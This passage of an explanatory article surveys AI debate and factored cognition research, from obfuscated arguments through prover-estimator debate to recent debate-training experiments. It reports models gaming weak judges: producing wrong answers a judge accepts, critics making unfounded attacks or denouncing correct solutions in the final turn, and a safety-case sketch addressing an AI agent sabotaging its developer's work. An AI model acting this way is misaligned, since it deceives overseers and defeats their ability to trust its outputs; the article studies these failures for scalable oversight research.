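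Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require too much computation. The new observation in December 2020 was that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, with arguments that resembled honest ones.

### How strong the evidence is

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published example trees for three of the questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. For comparison, they also laid out parts of some honest arguments. Each part covered less than half of the full argument but had around 30 nodes. At the ends of these honest trees, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. So a judge can't distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one by its length or its dependence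 on many steps.

It is much less certain whether other experts could find the flaws. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to any experts, Barnes answered "Not systematically" and said it would be exciting if people ran such experiments. In an April 2021 podcast interview, Barnes told Daniel Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. Barnes found some of the mechanics arguments a bit suspicious because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but would have no such intuition in quantum physics.

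The logic construction proves that such arguments exist, but the claim that experts can routinely write convincing ones about real subjects rests on a few physics questions and the opinion of the people who wrote them. An experiment in which other physicists quickly found the flaws would weaken that claim. It might not settle the question for AI systems, because Barnes thought models could be better at the strategy than people.

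### The same problem in amplification

Barnes briefly argued that iterated amplification has the same problem. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. Such a decomposition gives a wrong answer, and people can't always distinguish it from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

The factoring example shows how this could happen. Someone who wants to know whether a large number has a prime factor might split the possible factors into many small ranges and ask the model about each one. The model can't find the factors, so it answers "no" every time. Nearly all the answers are right, but the combined answer is wrong. Amplification can fail in this way without anyone intending to deceive, because the person only has to choose an unsuitable decomposition.

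### Checking every step, one branch or a sample

Neither Ought nor OpenAI explained how well each way of checking an argument would work on an obfuscated one, but the logic construction supports an inference about this.

Judging every step, as Ought did with its film-review trees, should work in principle. Some judge will see the false leaf, and the weakest-link rule will then reject the argument. But this requires one judgment per leaf, and the judges must almost never make mistakes. In a tree with 1,048,576 leaves, judges who wrongly reject one sound step in a million would still reject about 65% of sound arguments. Barnes and Christiano also pointed out that anyone who can run this many checks doesn't need debate, because the debaters can write out their arguments and a model trained to imitate a human can look for flaws.

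Methods that follow one branch chosen by the experts, including debate and Ought's Most Interesting Branch, fail on obfuscated arguments. The honest expert has to guess at every fork and reaches the false leaf with probability 1/N. Under OpenAI's later rules, debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. Honest debaters who know where the flaw is regain it when they reach the flaw, but those who are guessing usually don't.

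Checking random steps requires no help from the experts, but it fails unless the sample covers much of the tree or the argument has many flaws.

Ought's difficulty was different, because its judges made mistakes about small steps whose flaws the experts could see. Ought (2020) found that the experts rated their false claims as more clearly false than the judges did. Better rebuttals might have closed that gap, but they would not help an expert who can't locate the flaw, even if the judge evaluates every step correctly. A large tree could have both problems. OpenAI's honest trees often needed judges who were at least 99% confident, but Ought's judges disagreed widely about a few short quotes.

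The two teams knew each other's work. William Saunders helped carry out Ought's film-review research and later built the web interface for OpenAI's debates. Barnes gave feedback on Ought's report about that research, and Barnes and colleagues thanked Stuhlmüller and others at Ought for conversations. Rohin Shah covered both groups' write-ups in issue 86 of his Alignment Newsletter in February 2020. These contacts do not show that Ought's results led OpenAI to the obfuscated arguments problem.

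### Whether debate needs factored cognition

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argued that debate might work even if the factored cognition hypothesis is false. He assumed instead that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation of what is wrong with it that a human can understand. A bad defeater has its own defeater. In his example, one AI system advises someone who found $100 to spend it on a kitten, and the other objects that the person might soon have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets.

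Demski proposed giving a debater one point for a reply that seems decisive and taking two points from the opponent. A debater whose argument has failed is then better off conceding than continuing to argue dishonestly. In this version, debate mainly corrects the judge's mistakes, and nobody has to show that it approximates HCH.

Shah replied by separating two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can either answer any given question or find a good way to decompose it. In the weak version, every correct answer has a tree of subquestions in which a person can check each step, though they may not be able to find that tree. Amplification requires the strong version, while debate requires only the weak one and debaters who can find the tree.

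Shah also claimed that Demski's assumption about defeaters implies the weak version. Demski replied that even if Plato ate fish two days before meeting Socrates, no argument could establish it today, so a true answer can lack a tree of this kind. Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumptions do not seem to imply the weak version, but he pointed out that if every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge, no scoring rule can single out honesty. Demski conceded that his scoring helps, at best, under strange assumptions that make debate look doomed anyway. He became somewhat less confident in debate but still held his main point that it might resist manipulation even if the factored cognition hypothesis fails.

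Obfuscated arguments are a serious difficulty for Demski's proposal because they succeed even though they satisfy his assumption. The false leaf is a defeater that a person could understand, but neither debater can find it. Shah's version at least separately requires that the debaters be able to find the tree. Barnes said in the same discussion that, because of obfuscated arguments, debaters with limited computing power probably can't help anyone supervise problems outside NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check.

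### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano traced part of the problem to the difference between step-by-step reasoning and knowledge generalised from data. A physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer because an approach has worked on many similar problems, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check. In a debate, a model could claim that its approach had worked on both the first and second halves of its training data, and let its opponent challenge either claim. But the model would not retain how well the approach had worked on every example, so neither debater could identify which half to dispute.

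The alternative they were considering was Christiano's idea of learning the prior, also called imitative generalization. It goes through the data once and puts what it learns into a form that people can use. Barnes explained it to Filan with photographs of dogs, labelled by people who know nothing about breeds. If every husky in the training photographs is standing in snow, an ordinary model may learn to label any snowy picture as a husky. Imitative generalization instead searches for a book of instructions, z, that gives a high value to

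log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z before they see the data, and the sum measures how well people who follow the instructions predict the known label yᵢ of each picture xᵢ. A rule about snow fits the training pictures, but people find it implausible as a description of a breed, so instructions that describe a grey, fluffy, wolf-like dog with pointed ears score higher. People then use these instructions to label new pictures, and a model learns to imitate those people. If the instructions were too long for anyone to read, people would assess them with the help of debate or amplification.

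Barnes said the team had no version that seemed likely to work in practice. The main difficulty was finding a form for z that is about as easy to optimise as a neural network but that people can still understand.

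## Attempts to get round the problem, 2021 to 2026

After the film-review experiments, Ought turned to systems in which machine-learning models do the small tasks. In April 2022 it explained its reasons in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which also appeared on its website as *The spectrum* (2022). An outcome-based system learns from a score for its final result, while in a process-based system people understand and supervise each step.

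Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. For the tasks it cared about, such as policy or forecasts several decades ahead, results come too late to learn from or never come. A system that learns from results may also game the measure, which Ought feared could end in catastrophe once systems were capable enough. Its example of a good process was a literature review on iron supplements, in which the system pins down the question, searches for studies, checks each for relevance, design and risk of bias, discards those that fail and summarises the rest.

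Ought still called factored cognition the fundamental problem in building such systems, and it did not cite its own experiments or obfuscated arguments as a reason for its new direction. It conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure. Supervising every step works for a literature review with a few dozen steps, but it doesn't help with an argument too large for anyone to check in full, which is the case a group of theorists took up.

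### Short computations and long explanations

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. One AI system writes out its whole computation in steps that a human can judge, its opponent points to a faulty step, and the human checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because the opponent has enough computing power to go through all the steps. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is.

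*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out in steps a human can judge may be far too long to produce. During training, a model can learn shortcuts that let it answer with a short computation, but a human can't judge the steps of that computation. A version that a human could judge might be as long as the model's entire training data.

Recursion avoids writing out the full computation. Suppose the short computation has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a human can judge. The full version has a million steps. In a two-level debate, the first debater writes out the short computation, the opponent picks one step, and the first debater expands only that one, so they write out only 2,000 steps. But the opponent has to know which of the 1,000 short steps is wrong before anyone expands it. If neither debater knows, the opponent has to check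 them all, and recursion no longer reduces the work.

In one proposed remedy, the second debater gives the first a related problem whose answer the second already knows. In the factoring example, the second debater could multiply two primes and ask which range contains a factor of the product. If the first debater can't answer, they probably don't know the answers about the original number either. This method works for only some problems.

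### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, dropped the requirement that the honest side find the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
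2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol draws true-or-false answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim.
5. Alice gains points if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses points if it was off in the other direction. Bob's score is the negative of hers.
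6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round a human judge decides the claim, and Alice's score depends on that verdict.

Alice's score for a round is s(v − p) times a weight, where p is Bob's earlier probability, v is the implied answer (1 for true, 0 for false), and s is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 30%. If Alice says 90% was too high, she gains 0.6 on average, before weighting. The weight grows every round, so an honest Alice who loses points early recovers them when Bob's inconsistency is revealed.

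The factoring example shows why obfuscation no longer gives a debater an advantage. Alice claims that a large number has no prime factor up to its square root, and splits the candidates into ten ranges. Both debaters know from a quick test that there is a factor, but neither can find it. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each has a 10% chance of being the one, which is consistent with his view that Alice's main claim is false. Alice then picks a range and says that 10% is too high. She has a 90% chance of being right and gaining 0.1, and a 10% chance of being wrong and losing 0.9, so her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Her expected gain from saying "too low" is also zero. In the older kind of debate, Bob would usually have lost because he couldn't name the range, but here he only has to state his uncertainty accurately.

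Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under the protocol, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it expects a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how unstable the argument is. They also proved that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with computing power comparable to hers who limits her average score to P/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

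The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train one. The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

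### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims can cause only small errors in the main claim. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose people will accept that a drug works if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 support it, 17 of those would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 support it, a single flawed study is enough, and ρ is 50. If a claim depends on all q of its subclaims, as the conclusion of a proof does, ρ equals q.

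*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) turned this measure into a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of her argument, and she loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues there. Suppose Alice says 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when fewer than half do. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking one of those 17, even if he can't tell which they are. Over d levels, his chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d.

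The table shows what this means for a three-level argument in which every claim splits in the same way.

| Support needed at each level | ρ | Claims at the bottom | Debates until Bob catches a lie, on average at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99, with 66 in favour | 3.9 | 970,299 | 59 |
| A majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 50 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

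Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one works for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only through questions and answers. In the logical construction of an obfuscated argument, each claim needs both of its halves, so ρ is 2 at every split and ρ^d equals the number of leaves. No protocol of this kind can reliably find the false leaf without checking a large share of the leaves. This result gives a firmer mathematical basis to Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that a judge can't trust such an argument. It doesn't settle whether Bob's own knowledge of the subject could help.

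Under both protocols, an unstable argument loses even when its conclusion is true. This is safe, but it makes the protocols useless for any question whose only good arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may be unstable, while conclusions from many noisy studies may not be. They propose using a proof-checking program such as Lean to verify the mathematical subclaims and debate to judge the others.

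### How much the new protocol changes

When the 2025 protocol came out, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. Another researcher asked whether this was because Barnes already knew that the problem affects only whether honest arguments can win. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem. Judges can protect themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then they also lose the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

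This assessment seems right for the physics arguments as OpenAI's debaters wrote them, because those arguments left judges almost no room for doubt. But Barnes also thought it plausible that the debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

Only experiments can show how often people manage this. Barnes wanted them to use informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with the debate, and to test whether those judges get the right answer very reliably. An experiment that aims only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each one gets few resources and little depth. Another participant in the discussion thought oversight experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments.

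The answer matters for plans that already rely on the protocol. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its own company's work. The developer would train the agent through prover-estimator debate and keep training it while it is in use. The developer would then argue that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game means being mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate a few errors. The agent would work in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours between resets.

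One of the sketch's main assumptions is that there are no obfuscated arguments, and the protocol needs stability to meet it. Where stability fails, the protocol returns no answer, so Buhl and colleagues regard instability as a threat to usefulness, not safety. The sketch also requires human judges who reliably reward right answers, and it requires evidence that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

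### Training models to debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, and larger commercial models decided the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and the prover barely changed during training. Many of the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

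Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to break down a question or judge the pieces. They kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation.

Other experiments trained stronger models on a simpler game, in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and a weaker model judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. When only the judge's verdict guided the training, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known right answers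 reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on known answers.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

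They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on an easier set of mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded attacks, and the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that a solution was right, then denounced it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. These results came from a single illustrative set of runs.

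Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many answers and keeping those that did best with the judge. For each question it drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. Its 28 main questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but picking the most effective critiques did not measurably improve accuracy further. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but made results worse with proofs. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested code, logic and mathematics, found no benefit from rebuttals.

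In all of these simpler games, the judge sees the whole solution and the critic attacks it directly. Nobody breaks a claim into subclaims and follows one branch, so the results provide little evidence about factored cognition and could not have revealed the obfuscated arguments problem in its original form. Arcadia Alignment's next steps include protocols that encourage recursive splitting. The critics' tricks are relevant to Barnes's point about judges, however, because the judge they worked on was a weak model, and a trained person might have done better.

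### A million steps without a mistake

The strongest evidence that long chains of small tasks can work comes from research that doesn't involve debate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a system of language-model agents solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Relatively small models were good enough to do this. Each agent received only the information it needed for one move. Several agents proposed each move, and the system accepted a proposal once it led every other by a set number of votes, k. The system also discarded badly formatted replies, since a model that gets the format wrong has often got the reasoning wrong too.

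If each vote is right with probability p, there is only one wrong alternative, and a move needs a lead of k votes to win, the right move wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With p at 0.9 and k at 8, a step fails about once in 43 million, and the method solves the whole puzzle about 98% of the time. Ought's relay did not use voting to guard against mistakes.

This result counts against the broad pessimism of critics such as Wentworth, at least as a prediction about machines. A very long task can succeed even though no worker sees more than a small part of it. But the designers fixed the steps in advance and tested only how well the agents carried them out. Ought's participants had to break the problem down themselves, and Wentworth's complaint was mainly that people are bad at that.

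The puzzle also has almost exactly as many moves as an obfuscated argument has leaves after 20 rounds of splitting, but the moves are much easier to check. The rules determine whether a move is right, so a short program can check every one, and voting works because each agent is more likely to be right than wrong. In an obfuscated argument, nobody knows which leaf is false, so asking more people will not reveal it. Ought's film-review experiments had no automatic check either, because no program could decide whether a few quotes justified a claim about a film.
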